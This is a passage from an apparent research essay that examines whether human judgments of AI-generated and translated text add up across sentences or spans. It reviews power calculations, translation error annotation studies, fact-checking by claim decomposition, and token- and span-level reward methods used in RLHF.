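To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, we need roughly this many judgments in each context:

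n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. For 60 and 70 per cent, this gives 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 350. Smaller differences need far more:

| Rate in the first context | Rate in the second context | Judgments per context |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 95 |
| 60% | 70% | 350 |
| 60% | 65% | 1,470 |
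| 50% | 52.4% | 6,800 |

The last row is realistic for small edits. In an experiment in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), participants compared texts with more or fewer of the words that language models seem to have learned to overuse, and chose the text with more of them 52.4 per cent of the time. If changing a word had no effect in one context and an effect of that size in another, we would need nearly 14,000 judgments to detect the interaction.

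For the first row, 95 judgments per context would let us show that the rates differ, but not reliably that one is below 50 per cent and the other above it. We would need about 250 per context to have an 80 per cent chance of confirming that reversal.

A response of twenty sentences has 190 pairs of sentences. Testing every pair, with 350 judgments in each of two contexts, would take about 133,000 judgments. According to a review that Molitor and colleagues cite, the middle half of published conjoint studies collected between 3,000 and 11,000 choices, enough to test four to fifteen pairs. We would therefore have to choose the pairs carefully, or look for types of interaction that recur across many responses, such as between a claim and its evidence. Testing all 190 pairs would also produce nine or ten false alarms on average even if no sentences interacted, so we would need a stricter threshold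 for each pair.

These figures assume independent judgments. If the same annotator judges many pairs, the answers are likely to resemble each other, so we need more of them. Checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look significant also makes false positives more likely. Molitor and colleagues simulated a study with no real effects and checked it after every ten respondents. By 2,500 respondents, an ordinary test had given a false positive in about 35 per cent of the simulations. Their method, which adjusts for repeated checking, stayed below 5 per cent. In other simulations with real effects of moderate size, it often let the researchers stop early, in many cases reducing the sample by more than a quarter on average.

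### Splices that don't fit

Sentences often can't be recombined freely the way attributes in a table usually can. Suppose span a is "It also charges no monthly fee". The word "also" fits if the context has already mentioned another benefit, but is out of place if it hasn't. Judges may then prefer span a less often in the second context because of that one word, even if they value the information equally in both.

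Deleting "also" in the second context would change the span we are testing. To check whether the deletion matters, we can compare the sentence with and without "also" in the first context, where both versions make sense. If judges clearly prefer one version, the deletion could explain some of the difference between contexts. It is better to write a and b so that both fit every context before collecting any judgments.

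Clashes of content are different because they are the interactions we want to measure. If an answer recommends A and then argues for B, editing the argument to fit would remove the interaction. Hainmueller and Hopkins excluded implausible immigrants, such as doctors with no college education. This made the profiles more believable, but it meant that they couldn't learn how people would judge those combinations. For a reward that will train a language model, we should keep any combination that the model might write.

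Annotators may also remember a pair of spans from one context and repeat their choice in the other, which would make the contexts seem more alike than they are. Ham and colleagues tested both political studies for effects of earlier profiles, the order of the two profiles, and fatigue, and found no clear evidence of any. But most attributes in those studies changed between questions, so the profiles were harder to remember than a repeated sentence would be.

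### Pooling annotators

Pooling annotators with different rewards doesn't create a false interaction in the swap test, as long as each annotator's rewards are additive. Each annotator then prefers a to b at the same rate in both contexts, so the overall rate, which is an average of the individual rates, is also the same in both.

This holds only if the same mix of annotators judges both contexts. Suppose that in either context, specialists choose *a* 90 per cent of the time and everyone else chooses at random. If specialists supply 80 per cent of the judgments in one context and 20 per cent in the other, the overall rates of choosing *a* are 82 and 58 per cent. The pooled data show a large interaction even though no annotator's preference depends on the context. Assigning annotators to contexts at random prevents this, as does having every annotator judge both.

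A false interaction can still appear when we compare responses that differ in both spans. In the earlier example of two improvements that matter to only half of the judges, each improvement passes the swap test, but a response with both beats one with neither less often than additive rewards would predict. A span-swap study should therefore include some comparisons in which both spans differ. If the separate swaps pass the test but these comparisons fail, differences between annotators are a likely cause.

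Pooling annotators' judgments can also hide real interactions. If half of the annotators choose *a* 80 per cent of the time in the first context and 20 per cent in the second, and the other half do the reverse, the overall rate is 50 per cent in both contexts. To detect these interactions, we need enough judgments from each annotator, or from groups of similar annotators like those in Goplerud and colleagues' analysis.

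### Experiments on AI responses

Few researchers have used conjoint or factorial designs to study AI responses. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) observes that conjoint analysis is not yet a default method in human-computer interaction research. Its examples concern whole systems, such as care robots and smart homes, rather than parts of a text. The two most relevant experiments varied two features of a chatbot's replies independently, but measured trust and persuasion instead of preference.

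Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss driverless cars with a chatbot. It either complimented them or stayed neutral in tone, and either came round to their opinion or kept giving both sides. Afterwards, people rated how authentic it seemed, from 1 to 7:

| | Gives both sides | Agrees with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 3.71 | 4.09 |
| Compliments | 4.03 | 3.55 |

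Agreement raised the rating by 0.38 when the tone was neutral and lowered it by 0.48 when the chatbot gave compliments. Averaged over the two tones, it had almost no effect, like the reason in the savings-account answer. The interaction was statistically significant (p = 0.033). But each mean has a standard error of about 0.2, so the evidence for each effect alone is weaker than the evidence that the two differ.

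The other experiment, reported in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), had 407 people in Britain read experts' advice on a fictional flood-barrier project. A chatbot then argued against the experts. It used the same arguments with everyone, but for some people it added greetings, praise and emojis, and for some it explained the arguments in terms of their work or hobbies. The researchers measured how far people's confidence in the experts fell on a 100-point scale.

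The warm tone and the tailored explanations each reduced the chatbot's effect by about 7 points when used alone. If these reductions had added up, using both would have reduced the effect by about 14 points. The measured reduction was about 4 points, which couldn't be distinguished from zero. However, the study could reliably detect only interactions somewhat larger than the one it estimated, so the true interaction may be smaller. Neither feature detectably changed people's final decision about the project's budget.

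Both experiments show that two features of a reply can have a combined effect quite different from the sum of their separate effects. They varied the style of whole replies, not individual spans, so they don't measure how often sentences interact.

Larger datasets of ratings are harder to interpret when the responses' features weren't varied at random. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), longer and more relevant answers tended to get higher ratings, and the weight of each feature varied with the user's request. This variation is compatible with stand-alone span rewards, which may depend on the prompt but not on the other spans in the response.

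Using language models as judges would make a large span-swap study much cheaper, but they may not reproduce people's interactions. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer the questions from six published conjoint studies in place of the original participants. The models often matched how frequently people chose each level of an attribute, but did poorly at matching the combinations that people chose and the sizes of effects. More recent models may do better. Because interactions depend on combinations, a model could match people's average preference for every span while missing all of their interactions. If a developer's training data come from a model judge, however, that judge's preferences are the ones to test, and the developer can collect thousands of judgments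 for each pair of spans.

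## Do people's judgments of a text add up across its spans?

A span-swap test on AI responses would need thousands of new judgments. In machine translation, annotators have already marked individual errors in passages and also scored or compared the same passages as a whole. Nobody collected these data to look for interactions between spans, but we can use them to check how well a sum of error penalties matches an overall verdict. Research on fact-checking and on feedback about chatbot responses covers text closer to the kind used in RLHF.

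### One point for a minor error, five for a major one

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a widely used system for marking translation errors. An annotator highlights each error, gives it a category such as grammar or mistranslation, and rates how severe it is. The weights that researchers usually apply come from *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021):

penalty = 1 × (number of minor errors) + 5 × (number of major errors)

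A minor punctuation error carries a penalty of only 0.1. If a passage is too garbled for the annotator to pick out separate errors, all its spans are in effect merged into one, which gets a single penalty of 25, the same as five major errors.

The formula gives an error the same penalty whatever other errors surround it. But the annotator reads the surrounding text before choosing a severity, and may call a wrong word a major error only because an earlier sentence makes it misleading. The penalties therefore depend partly on context. Even if their sum matched people's overall scores perfectly, that wouldn't show that each span has a score independent of the text around it.

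### Marking the errors, then scoring the whole

In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) had each annotator highlight every error in a translated passage and mark it minor or major. The same annotator then scored the passage from 0 to 100 with the highlights still visible. The passages were German translations of 207 English originals, produced by twelve translation systems and one human translator. Eight bilingual annotators did the first run, and ten professional translators repeated it.

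The researchers searched for the weights that made the sum of an annotator's penalties correlate best with the same annotator's overall scores. The best ratio was 1 to 4.8, very close to the usual 1 to 5. This supports the relative weights, but the search considered only sums, so it would have produced a best ratio even if errors interacted strongly. The fit was also loose, even though translation is the kind of case that suits a sum, because more errors nearly always make a translation worse. The number of major errors correlated with the overall score at −0.52, which accounts for about 27 per cent of the score's variance, and the number of minor errors correlated at only −0.20.

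Kocmi and colleagues also compared both kinds of score with gold-standard annotations that independent experts had made for WMT, an annual machine-translation conference. They measured agreement using a version of Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings match and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| | Whole scores | Span sums | Errors marked per passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0.227 | 0.170 | 0.45 |
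| Second run | 0.250 | 0.236 | 1.00 |

In both runs, the whole scores agreed with the experts better than the span sums did. This does not show that the annotators noticed interactions that the sum missed, because the gold standard is itself a sum of MQM penalties. If the whole scores reflected interactions, they should have agreed less with the gold standard, unless the experts' severity ratings already took the same interactions into account.

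A more likely explanation is that annotators noticed problems they didn't mark. The experts marked 3.37 errors per passage, several times as many as the annotators in either run. A passage whose errors were all left unmarked has a span penalty of 0, the same as a flawless passage, so only the whole-passage scores can distinguish the two. The gap between the two kinds of score was also much smaller in the second run, where annotators marked more errors, though two runs with different annotators can't establish a trend.

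More direct evidence comes from an attention check in which the researchers replaced part of some translations with random words. Annotators marked the random words only 56 per cent of the time, but 86 per cent of the time they gave the damaged version a lower overall score than the original.

Some of the omissions were deliberate. In one example from the annotators' tutorial, annotators are supposed to mark nothing in a translation that is correct but sounds unnatural, and give it about 70. In another, they are supposed to mark a minor error for a single slightly wrong word, and give the translation 80. The span sums rank the first translation above the second, the reverse of the whole scores, even though neither example involves an interaction between spans.

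The two severity levels are also coarse. The tutorial has two examples of major errors, and the formula gives each a 5-point penalty. One translation says a dog that ran outside "stayed inside" and should get a score of 20. The other omits the dog altogether and should get 5.

The tutorial's scores show another difference between the two scales. If one major error takes a translation from 100 to 20, a second can't take off another 80, so later errors must take off less. A change of scale could remove this interaction. The interaction can't explain the gap in the table, because Kendall's tau uses only the order of the scores.

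In one of the researchers' examples, the marked spans do interact. A system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" with *eingegeben*, a German verb for entering data, which takes the auxiliary *habe*. The right verb, *eingetreten*, takes *bin*. The annotator marked both *habe* and *eingegeben*, so the formula counts two errors where a reader would see one mistake. Correcting both words fixes the sentence, but correcting only one leaves it ungrammatical.

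Unmarked errors remain common in newer data. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), highly skilled translators found 90 per cent of the errors that annotators had marked for WMT using Kocmi and colleagues' method. The WMT annotators had marked only 21 per cent of the errors that the skilled translators found. In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), a successor method that shows several translations of the same text at once, annotators still give an overall score as well as marking errors.

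### When two translations share an error

If penalties add up, an error that appears in two translations should cancel when we compare them, but only if the annotator marks it the same way both times. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, found that annotators often don't. Professional translators judged the same translations in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two translations without marking anything.

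When annotators saw one translation at a time, they marked shared errors consistently 27 per cent of the time in Chinese-to-English translation and 45 per cent in English-to-German. When they saw both translations together, these figures rose to 68 and 79 per cent. Much of the difference between two separately marked translations can therefore come from inconsistent marking of errors that both contain.

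Side-by-side marking also made annotators agree more about which translation was better. The measure here is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

| | Errors marked separately | Errors marked side by side | Overall choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

For English to German, the span sums from side-by-side marking were clearly more consistent across annotators than overall choices were. Consistent sums could still be inaccurate if they leave out something all the annotators care about. But the result suggests that careless or inconsistent marking accounts for much of the weakness of span sums in other studies. Because the same three people judged each translation in all three ways, we could also use the data to check whether people's overall choices differ from their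 own side-by-side sums more often when certain kinds of error occur together.

### Longer texts and critical errors

The MQM formula does not adjust for length. As Kocmi and colleagues point out, if we repeat a passage and its translation, the penalty doubles although the quality is the same. Translation companies usually divide by length, allowing, say, five minor errors per 1,000 words. This assumes that a text twice as long can contain twice as many errors and still be acceptable.

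Gladkoff, Han and Gasova (2025), in *Non-Linear Scoring Model for Translation Quality Evaluation*, asked quality managers at three large institutions how many minor errors they would accept in texts of one to twenty pages. They asked the questions in random order and told the managers to answer by intuition, without calculating. At all three institutions, the acceptable number grew more slowly than length, roughly as the logarithm of length. For long texts, proportional scaling overstated the acceptable number by up to 50 per cent. The study extends Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*. Its data are the limits managers said they would accept, not their judgments of actual translations, and the wording of the questions may also have encouraged them to depart from proportional answers.

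Gladkoff and colleagues present this as evidence against adding up penalties in the usual way. It is weaker evidence against stand-alone rewards in general. Suppose a manager accepts 2 errors in one page, 4 in two pages, 6 in four pages and 8 in eight pages. We can reproduce these limits by charging 1 for every error and giving credit for each page according to its position:

| Page | Credit per page | Total credit so far |
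|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 to 8 | 0.5 | 8 |

The manager accepts a text if its total reward isn't negative. Each page's reward depends only on its position and its number of errors, so no span's reward depends on another span.

We could instead give every page a credit of 2, so that an eight-page text has a credit of 16. For the limit to fall at the manager's 8 errors, the fifth and sixth errors must then subtract 2 each and the seventh and eighth 4 each. This is an interaction, because an error subtracts more when the text already has many others. The managers' answers fit both accounts equally well. To choose between them, we would have to compare how much correcting one error is worth in two texts of the same length, one with many errors and one with few.

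Gladkoff and colleagues suggest that each further error makes less of an impression on the reader, while the strain of reading a faulty text builds up. If every page counts equally in the text's favor, only the growing strain can explain the managers' answers, because the weakening impression would make the acceptable number of errors grow faster than the text's length.

Some scores depart from a sum because of the scoring formula rather than anyone's judgment. In *LQM*, Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues (2026) scored translations between English and Arabic dialects. They divided the total penalty by the number of words, subtracted the result from 1 and multiplied by 100, with a minimum score of 0. Two major errors bring a ten-word sentence down to 0, so a third can't lower the score further, even though the annotators never said that it didn't matter.

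Failing a text for a single very serious error can be consistent with adding up penalties across its spans. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, 2026), specialists marked errors in translations of the ancient physician Galen, with penalties of 1, 5 and 25 points for minor, major and critical errors. Each passage scored 100 minus its penalty points per 100 words, and needed at least 87 to pass. An otherwise perfect 250-word passage with one critical error would lose 10 points and score 90, but a separate rule fails any passage that contains a critical error. A large enough penalty for critical errors would produce exactly the same passes and fails without that rule, so the rule implies only that 25 points is too few.

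### Claims that depend on their context

Methods for fact-checking AI-generated text also split it into parts. FActScore (2023) uses a language model to break a text into short factual claims, checks each against a source such as Wikipedia, and reports the share the source supports.

The result depends on how finely the method splits the text. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) applied several splitting methods to the same biographies, which twelve language models had written about 500 people. Depending on the method, the average number of claims faithful to the original text ranged from 20 to 42 per biography, and the biographies' factuality scores also changed. If a developer gave one point for each true claim, the same biography could score twice as high with one method as with another. Scoring by the share of true claims doesn't solve the problem.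 A text with nine true claims and one false one scores 90 per cent, but if the method splits the false claim into three false claims, the score falls to 75 per cent.

Splitting a text can also change whether a claim appears true. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a biography of Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, that wrongly credits her with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. The claim that Ann Jansson won this medal can appear true on its own, because a fact-checker may match it with a document about someone else of the same name.

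Their solution is to rewrite each claim so that it has the same meaning on its own as it had in the text, while adding as little as possible. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is enough to identify her. If the rewrite also gave her date of birth and her club, the fact-checker would have to confirm those details too, and an error in either could make the original claim look false.

Gunjal and Durrett tested this on 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. They counted a verdict as correct only if it matched a human label and relied on a document about the right person:

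| Form of the claim | All claims | False or unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Original short claim | 68.7% | 22.4% |
| Rewritten with a simple instruction to add context | 76.2% | 33.6% |
| Rewritten to add only what is needed | 74.7% | 38.8% |

Context helped, especially with unsupported claims, but the fact-checker still got most of those wrong. The authors chose these biographies because they were ambiguous, so we can't infer from the figures how often context matters in ordinary text.

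Once a claim fully identifies its subject, we can check it without reading the rest of the text. But the rewriter had to read the rest to know which Ann Jansson the claim was about. Similarly, a judge has to read the recommendation in the savings-account answer to tell whether the reason fits it.

### A false story made of true statements

A text can mislead even if every claim in it is clear and true. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. Although each event happened, a text that describes the outing before the violence suggests that the outing provoked Mike, which shifts the blame to Amy.

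Zheng and colleagues built a test called MontageLie from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. A language model, GPT-4o mini, split each summary into events in chronological order. The researchers shuffled the events, and the model wrote a false story from them, one event at a time, as if they had happened in the new order. Each summary produced four false stories with different amounts of shuffling. In the easiest to detect, 80 to 90 per cent of pairs of events were in the wrong order, and in the hardest, 5 to 15 per cent were. Human checkers reviewed 200 of the false stories and found that nearly all kept the original events intact but changed the meaning.

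The researchers then measured how often an evaluator scored a true summary higher than a false one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Evaluator | What it checks | Average over four levels |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Each claim separately | 50.5% |
| SummaC-ZS | Each sentence separately | 51.6% |
| SummaC-Conv | Each sentence separately | 55.9% |
| AlignScore | Each sentence separately | 56.6% |
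| GPT-4o mini | The whole text | 64.2% |
| DoveScore | Each claim, and the order of events | 65.3% |

FActScore did no better than guessing, although it used GPT-4o mini, which scored 64.2 per cent when given whole texts. The sentence-based methods did slightly better, perhaps because a sentence can contain two events and the relation between them. GPT-4o mini is old by late 2026, and a current model would probably judge whole texts better. But a better model can't fix a method that checks each claim alone, because the individual claims are true.

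Stand-alone span rewards can't in general capture whether a text presents events in the right order, even though they can depend on position. For example, a summary might describe three of five events as a sequence, where the events are numbered in the order they happened. If the summary starts with event 1 and ends with event 3, putting event 2 in the middle gives the
 correct order (1, 2, 3), while event 4 gives a wrong one (1, 4, 3). If it starts with event 3 and ends with event 5, event 4 is the correct choice (3, 4, 5) and event 2 is wrong (3, 2, 5). The better middle event depends on the other two, so a judge who prefers the correct order violates preferential independence.

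Position is also a poor guide because a writer can tell a true story out of order, for example with a flashback. Zheng and colleagues had the model rewrite the summaries this way, and most evaluators' scores hardly changed. A misleading story differs from a flashback in the order of events it implies, which a reader has to infer from how the sentences connect.

DoveScore, the researchers' own method, explicitly includes an interaction. It separates events from facts that don't depend on order, such as someone's profession. It checks every claim, then counts the pairs of events that appear in the wrong order. It multiplies the share of true events by the share of pairs in the right order, so good ordering is worth more when more of the events are true. DoveScore averaged 65.3 per cent, compared with 50.5 for FActScore. But asking the same model about the whole text scored only one point lower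 on average, and slightly higher on the hardest level.

MontageLie tests accuracy, not preference. People would presumably prefer the true story if they knew what happened, but otherwise they might like the true and false stories equally. A judge's preferences can therefore satisfy the independence conditions only because the judge hasn't noticed that the parts combine into something false.

### Marking liked and disliked spans in AI responses

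CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, collected judgments of both spans and whole chatbot responses. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and AI papers. Four annotators saw two answers to each question, highlighted what they liked and disliked in each, ticked reasons from a list, and chose the better answer. The dataset covers 277 responses, with 145 liked spans and 1,303 disliked ones. The highlights average about 80 words, so most are passages rather than single words.

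All four annotators judged the same 100 items. They agreed moderately about which answer was better, with a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each answer wins half the time, this means two annotators agree on about 74 per cent of items. Their agreement about the exact spans and the reasons was negligible.

People could therefore agree on a total without agreeing on the parts, but the evidence for this is weak. The instructions didn't ask annotators to mark everything they liked or disliked, and CH-Wang and colleagues think annotators would often have endorsed marks that only someone else made. Two people who highlighted the same problem with slightly different boundaries also counted as disagreeing. We can more safely conclude that a missing mark doesn't mean a reward of zero. A developer who scored unmarked spans as zero would penalize the same passage or not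 depending on who read it.

Highlighting took annotators little extra time, 455 seconds per pair of answers compared with 419 seconds when they only chose the better answer. Because the dataset contains both highlights and choices, researchers could use it to test whether a weighted count of disliked spans predicts each annotator's choice, and whether adding terms for pairs of spans improves the prediction.

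CH-Wang and colleagues used the highlights for training instead. They asked the same Llama model to fix the disliked spans one at a time, from left to right, which produced a chain of versions of each response. They then trained copies of the model on different pairs of texts, treating the later version as the better one. People compared the trained models' answers to 40 new questions, and the researchers converted 263 of these comparisons into Elo scores. On this Bradley–Terry scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the time.

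| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 1383 |
| Two answers, ranked by an annotator | 277 | 1465 |
| Original and first revision | 277 | 1525 |
| Original and final revision | 277 | 1612 |
| Each version and the next, sampled | 277 | 1620 |
| Each version and the next, all | 1,303 | 1634 |

The model trained on all the successive versions should beat the one trained on ordinary rankings about 73 per cent of the time. It should beat the model trained only on original and final versions just 53 per cent of the time, and that advantage isn't statistically significant. The feedback on spans was clearly useful, but we can't tell from these results whether the value of a response is the sum of the values of its spans, because training on only the original and final versions worked almost as well without assuming that it is.

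### Half-revised responses

Training on successive versions assumes that every revision improves the response. CH-Wang and colleagues warn that this may be false, because a half-revised response can be inconsistent in style or goals and therefore worse than the original.

The savings-account answer shows how this can happen. Suppose the model recommends account B and gives the reason for B, and this answer scores 2. The judge slightly prefers account A, and dislikes both the recommendation and the reason. Revising both spans improves the answer, because recommending A with the reason for A scores 3. But if the model revises the recommendation first, the answer recommends A while arguing for B, and the score drops to 1. If it revises the reason first, the answer recommends B while arguing for A, and the score drops to 0.

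The reward changes by −1 and then +2 in the first order, and by −2 and then +3 in the second. Both add up to +1, but the training data would record the first step as an improvement, even though the judge would prefer the original 73 per cent of the time in the first order and 88 per cent in the second. This couldn't happen with stand-alone rewards, because a revision that helped at the end of the chain would help just as much at the start.

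The researchers reduced this risk by letting the model change the surrounding text when a revision would otherwise make the response incoherent. Training on pairs of successive versions also worked about as well as training on the same number of pairs of original and final versions (1620 against 1612), so harmful intermediate steps were probably too rare to do much damage. But the comparison is imprecise, and some training runs on successive versions failed badly with standard DPO. Half-revised responses may not be the cause, since other studies have found that DPO can fail when the two texts in a pair are very similar. Asking people to compare each version with the next would show directly how often a revision makes a response worse.

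## What do token- and span-level reward methods assume?

The errors people mark in a text often don't add up to their overall judgment of it, yet researchers have trained language models on sums of span rewards since at least 2023. In each method below, a span's reward can change with the text around it, so the spans don't have to be preferentially independent. Some of the methods instead assume that annotators' marks add up, or that a sum can replace an average. Others assume that preferences between whole responses also apply to single tokens, or that an algorithm can safely ignore the rewards of earlier spans.

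### Adding up marked errors

Fine-grained RLHF, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses people's marks most directly. For question answering, they trained three reward models. One scores each clause for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, another scores each sentence for false or unverifiable claims, and the third scores the whole answer for missing information. Apart from the drift penalty, the reward for an answer is

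r(y) = Σₖ wₖ Σⱼ Rₖ(x, y, j)

where k is the type of error, j is the span, and wₖ is a weight that the developer chooses. The reward models read the whole answer, so a span's score can depend on both earlier and later text.

Such a sum can miss how sentences relate to each other, as their own illustration shows. A model is asked whether water boils more quickly at high altitudes. Its first sentence says that water takes longer to boil there, and its second gives the reason that water boils at a lower temperature there. The first sentence gets +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for accuracy. The second is true, so it gets +0.3 and +0.5, and the answer gets another +0.3 for completeness. With equal weights, the total is 0.9. But the second sentence is offered as the reason for a false claim and actually supports the opposite answer, so a judge might well give it no credit.

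A reward model that reads the whole answer could in principle take this into account, but these models learn to reproduce annotators' marks. The sum can therefore match people's overall preferences only if the marks' effects on those preferences add. For example, how much an irrelevant clause matters relative to a false sentence can't depend on the answer's other errors. This is preferential independence again, applied to the marks instead of the text. The annotation rules make one exception. A span that is both irrelevant and false counts as one error, because annotators didn't check the facts in spans they had already marked as irrelevant.

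Wu and colleagues found that their method reduced all three types of error more than training on overall preferences did. But the method penalizes these errors, so the result doesn't show that the weighted sum matches what people prefer. The same workers also compared pairs of answers, so researchers could test the sum by checking how often it predicts those choices.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes Span-KTO, a training method that gets its labels from users instead of annotators. A language model read each message that software engineers sent to a coding assistant and judged whether it expressed approval or disapproval of the assistant's previous response. Of more than 500,000 labels, 20 per cent were negative, 3.5 per cent were positive, and the rest were neutral. Span-KTO makes responses with positive labels more likely than they were under the starting model and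 responses with negative labels less likely. A model trained this way solved 59.8 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, compared with 54.2 per cent for a model trained only to imitate all the responses.

Span-KTO treats each response in a conversation as a span and gives it a separate term in the training loss, so the labels don't have to be additive. However, it assumes that a user's message is about the response just before it. If a user points out after the fourth response that the second one introduced a bug, the fourth gets the negative label.

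### Fitting span rewards to whole preferences

Developers can avoid span labels by choosing span rewards that together predict people's choices between whole responses. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) first divides each response into spans, starting a new one wherever the model is sufficiently uncertain about the next token, as measured by the entropy of its predictions. After "Sierra", for example, "Nevada" is easy to predict and would probably stay in the same span. Some spans contain around twenty tokens.

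The reward model then scores each span in the light of the text before it. For a response with n spans, Yin and colleagues average these scores,

e(y) = (1/n) Σᵢ r(sᵢ | x, s₁ … sᵢ₋₁)

and fit the Bradley–Terry model to differences in e. They chose an average because, in the examples they looked at, the preferred responses seemed to have better spans on average. They note that other datasets may need a different rule.

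Like a sum, an average of context-conditioned span rewards can equal r(y) without an independence condition. We can choose the n span rewards so that they telescope to n · r(y) instead of r(y), which makes their average exactly r(y).

PPO then maximises the sum of the span rewards, which can rank responses differently from the average. For a response y with n spans and average reward r(y), the sum is n · r(y). A response with three spans worth 2 each has a higher average than one with eight spans worth 1 each, but a lower sum (6 against 8).

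Yin and colleagues adjust the rewards before training, which reduces this problem. They estimate the mean and standard deviation of span rewards at each relative position p, where p runs from just above 0 at the start of a response to 1 at the end:

Mean(p) = a · log p + b, and Std(p) = c · log p + d

They fit the constants a, b, c and d to a set of existing responses. They then subtract the mean from each span's reward and divide by the standard deviation. Suppose the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation 0.5 at every position. The three spans worth 2 become +1 each, for a total of 3, and the eight spans worth 1 become −1 each, for a total of −8. The better response now scores higher. But a response with twenty spans worth 1.6 each would total 4 and beat both, although its average is lower than the three-span response's. The adjustment removes the bonus for adding typical spans but still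 rewards adding spans that are slightly better than typical.

The adjustment also makes a span's reward depend on later text, because a span's relative position depends on how many spans follow it. Yin and colleagues report competitive results on three chatbot benchmarks, but these benchmarks don't measure how often the sum and the average disagree. Nikulkov's coherent reward models avoid the mismatch, because the changes in their scores always add up to the last score minus the first.

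### Preferences between single tokens

The methods so far compare whole responses or label spans. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, instead assume that a Bradley–Terry model applies to each pair of tokens. Write yₜ⁺ for the token at position t in the chosen response and h⁺ₜ₋₁ for the text before it, and use a minus sign for the rejected response. The assumption is

P(yₜ⁺ preferred to yₜ⁻) = σ(S(h⁺ₜ₋₁, yₜ⁺) − S(h⁻ₜ₋₁, yₜ⁻))

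In one version, the score S is the expected final reward if the starting model completes the response after the token. In the other, S is how much the token changes the expected reward. The method treats each token in the chosen response as preferred to the token at the same position in the rejected one, even though nobody judged these pairs and the two tokens follow different text.

The token-level model doesn't follow from a Bradley–Terry model for whole responses. In the savings-account example, suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either reason. The expected reward is 2 after "open A" and 1 after "open B", so the token-level model predicts that "open A" will win 73 per cent of the time. But if judges compare complete answers, those recommending A win only 67 per cent of the time on average.

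The two models can also rank two tokens in opposite orders. Suppose one token leads to a reward of 10 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise, while another always leads to a reward of 1. The first has the higher expected reward, 2 against 1, so the token-level model again predicts it will win 73 per cent of the time. In comparisons of complete responses, it wins only 42 per cent of the time, because a response that earns 10 gets at most one win per comparison, however large its margin.

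Nguyen and colleagues calculate the probability of preferring a whole response by multiplying the probabilities for its tokens. This gives the probability that the response wins every token comparison, which differs from the probability that a judge prefers it. For example, if two ten-token responses are identical, each token has a 50 per cent chance of winning, so the product is about 0.1 per cent for either response, whereas the probabilities of preferring each response should add up to 100 per cent. If we consider only the cases in which one response wins every comparison, the log-odds between the two responses are the sum of the differences in S.

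When S is the change in expected reward, this sum telescopes to the difference between the two response-level rewards, as the ordinary Bradley–Terry model requires, but it doesn't when S is the expected reward itself. Suppose two responses both earn a reward of 1, but after the first of two steps the expected reward was 0.9 for one and 0.5 for the other. Their sums are 1.9 and 1.5, so the first response scores higher only because its expected reward was higher after the first step.

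Despite this difference, the two versions performed almost identically. Starting from Llama 3 8B, they averaged 70.5 and 70.4 on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 66.2 for DPO. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the similarity to a correction both versions apply because the tokens follow different text. The scores show that the method trains a capable model, but they don't measure whether people's preferences follow the token-level formula. The method also compares tokens only up to the end of the shorter response, so if the longer response is better because of its last paragraph, the training loss may not include that paragraph.

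The paper acknowledges that a token can look good locally and still lead to a worse response. It presents the token-level model as an approximation for training and doesn't claim that improving individual tokens is always enough.

### Treating span rewards as independent random variables

A different kind of independence appears in *CTPD* (Nguyen, Phi and colleagues, 2026), a method for training a small model with the help of a larger one. The two models may split text into tokens differently. For example, one may split "unhelpful" into "un" and "helpful", and the other into "unhelp" and "ful". The method therefore compares the models over spans that start and end at the same characters in both, which in this example is the whole word.

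Each span's reward is the sum of DPO's token rewards, with the larger model as the reference. The method also uses two copies of the larger model, one trained to prefer chosen responses and the other trained to prefer rejected ones. It multiplies the span's reward by a weight that depends on how much more likely the span is under the first copy than under the second. Both the reward and the weight depend only on the span and the text before it.

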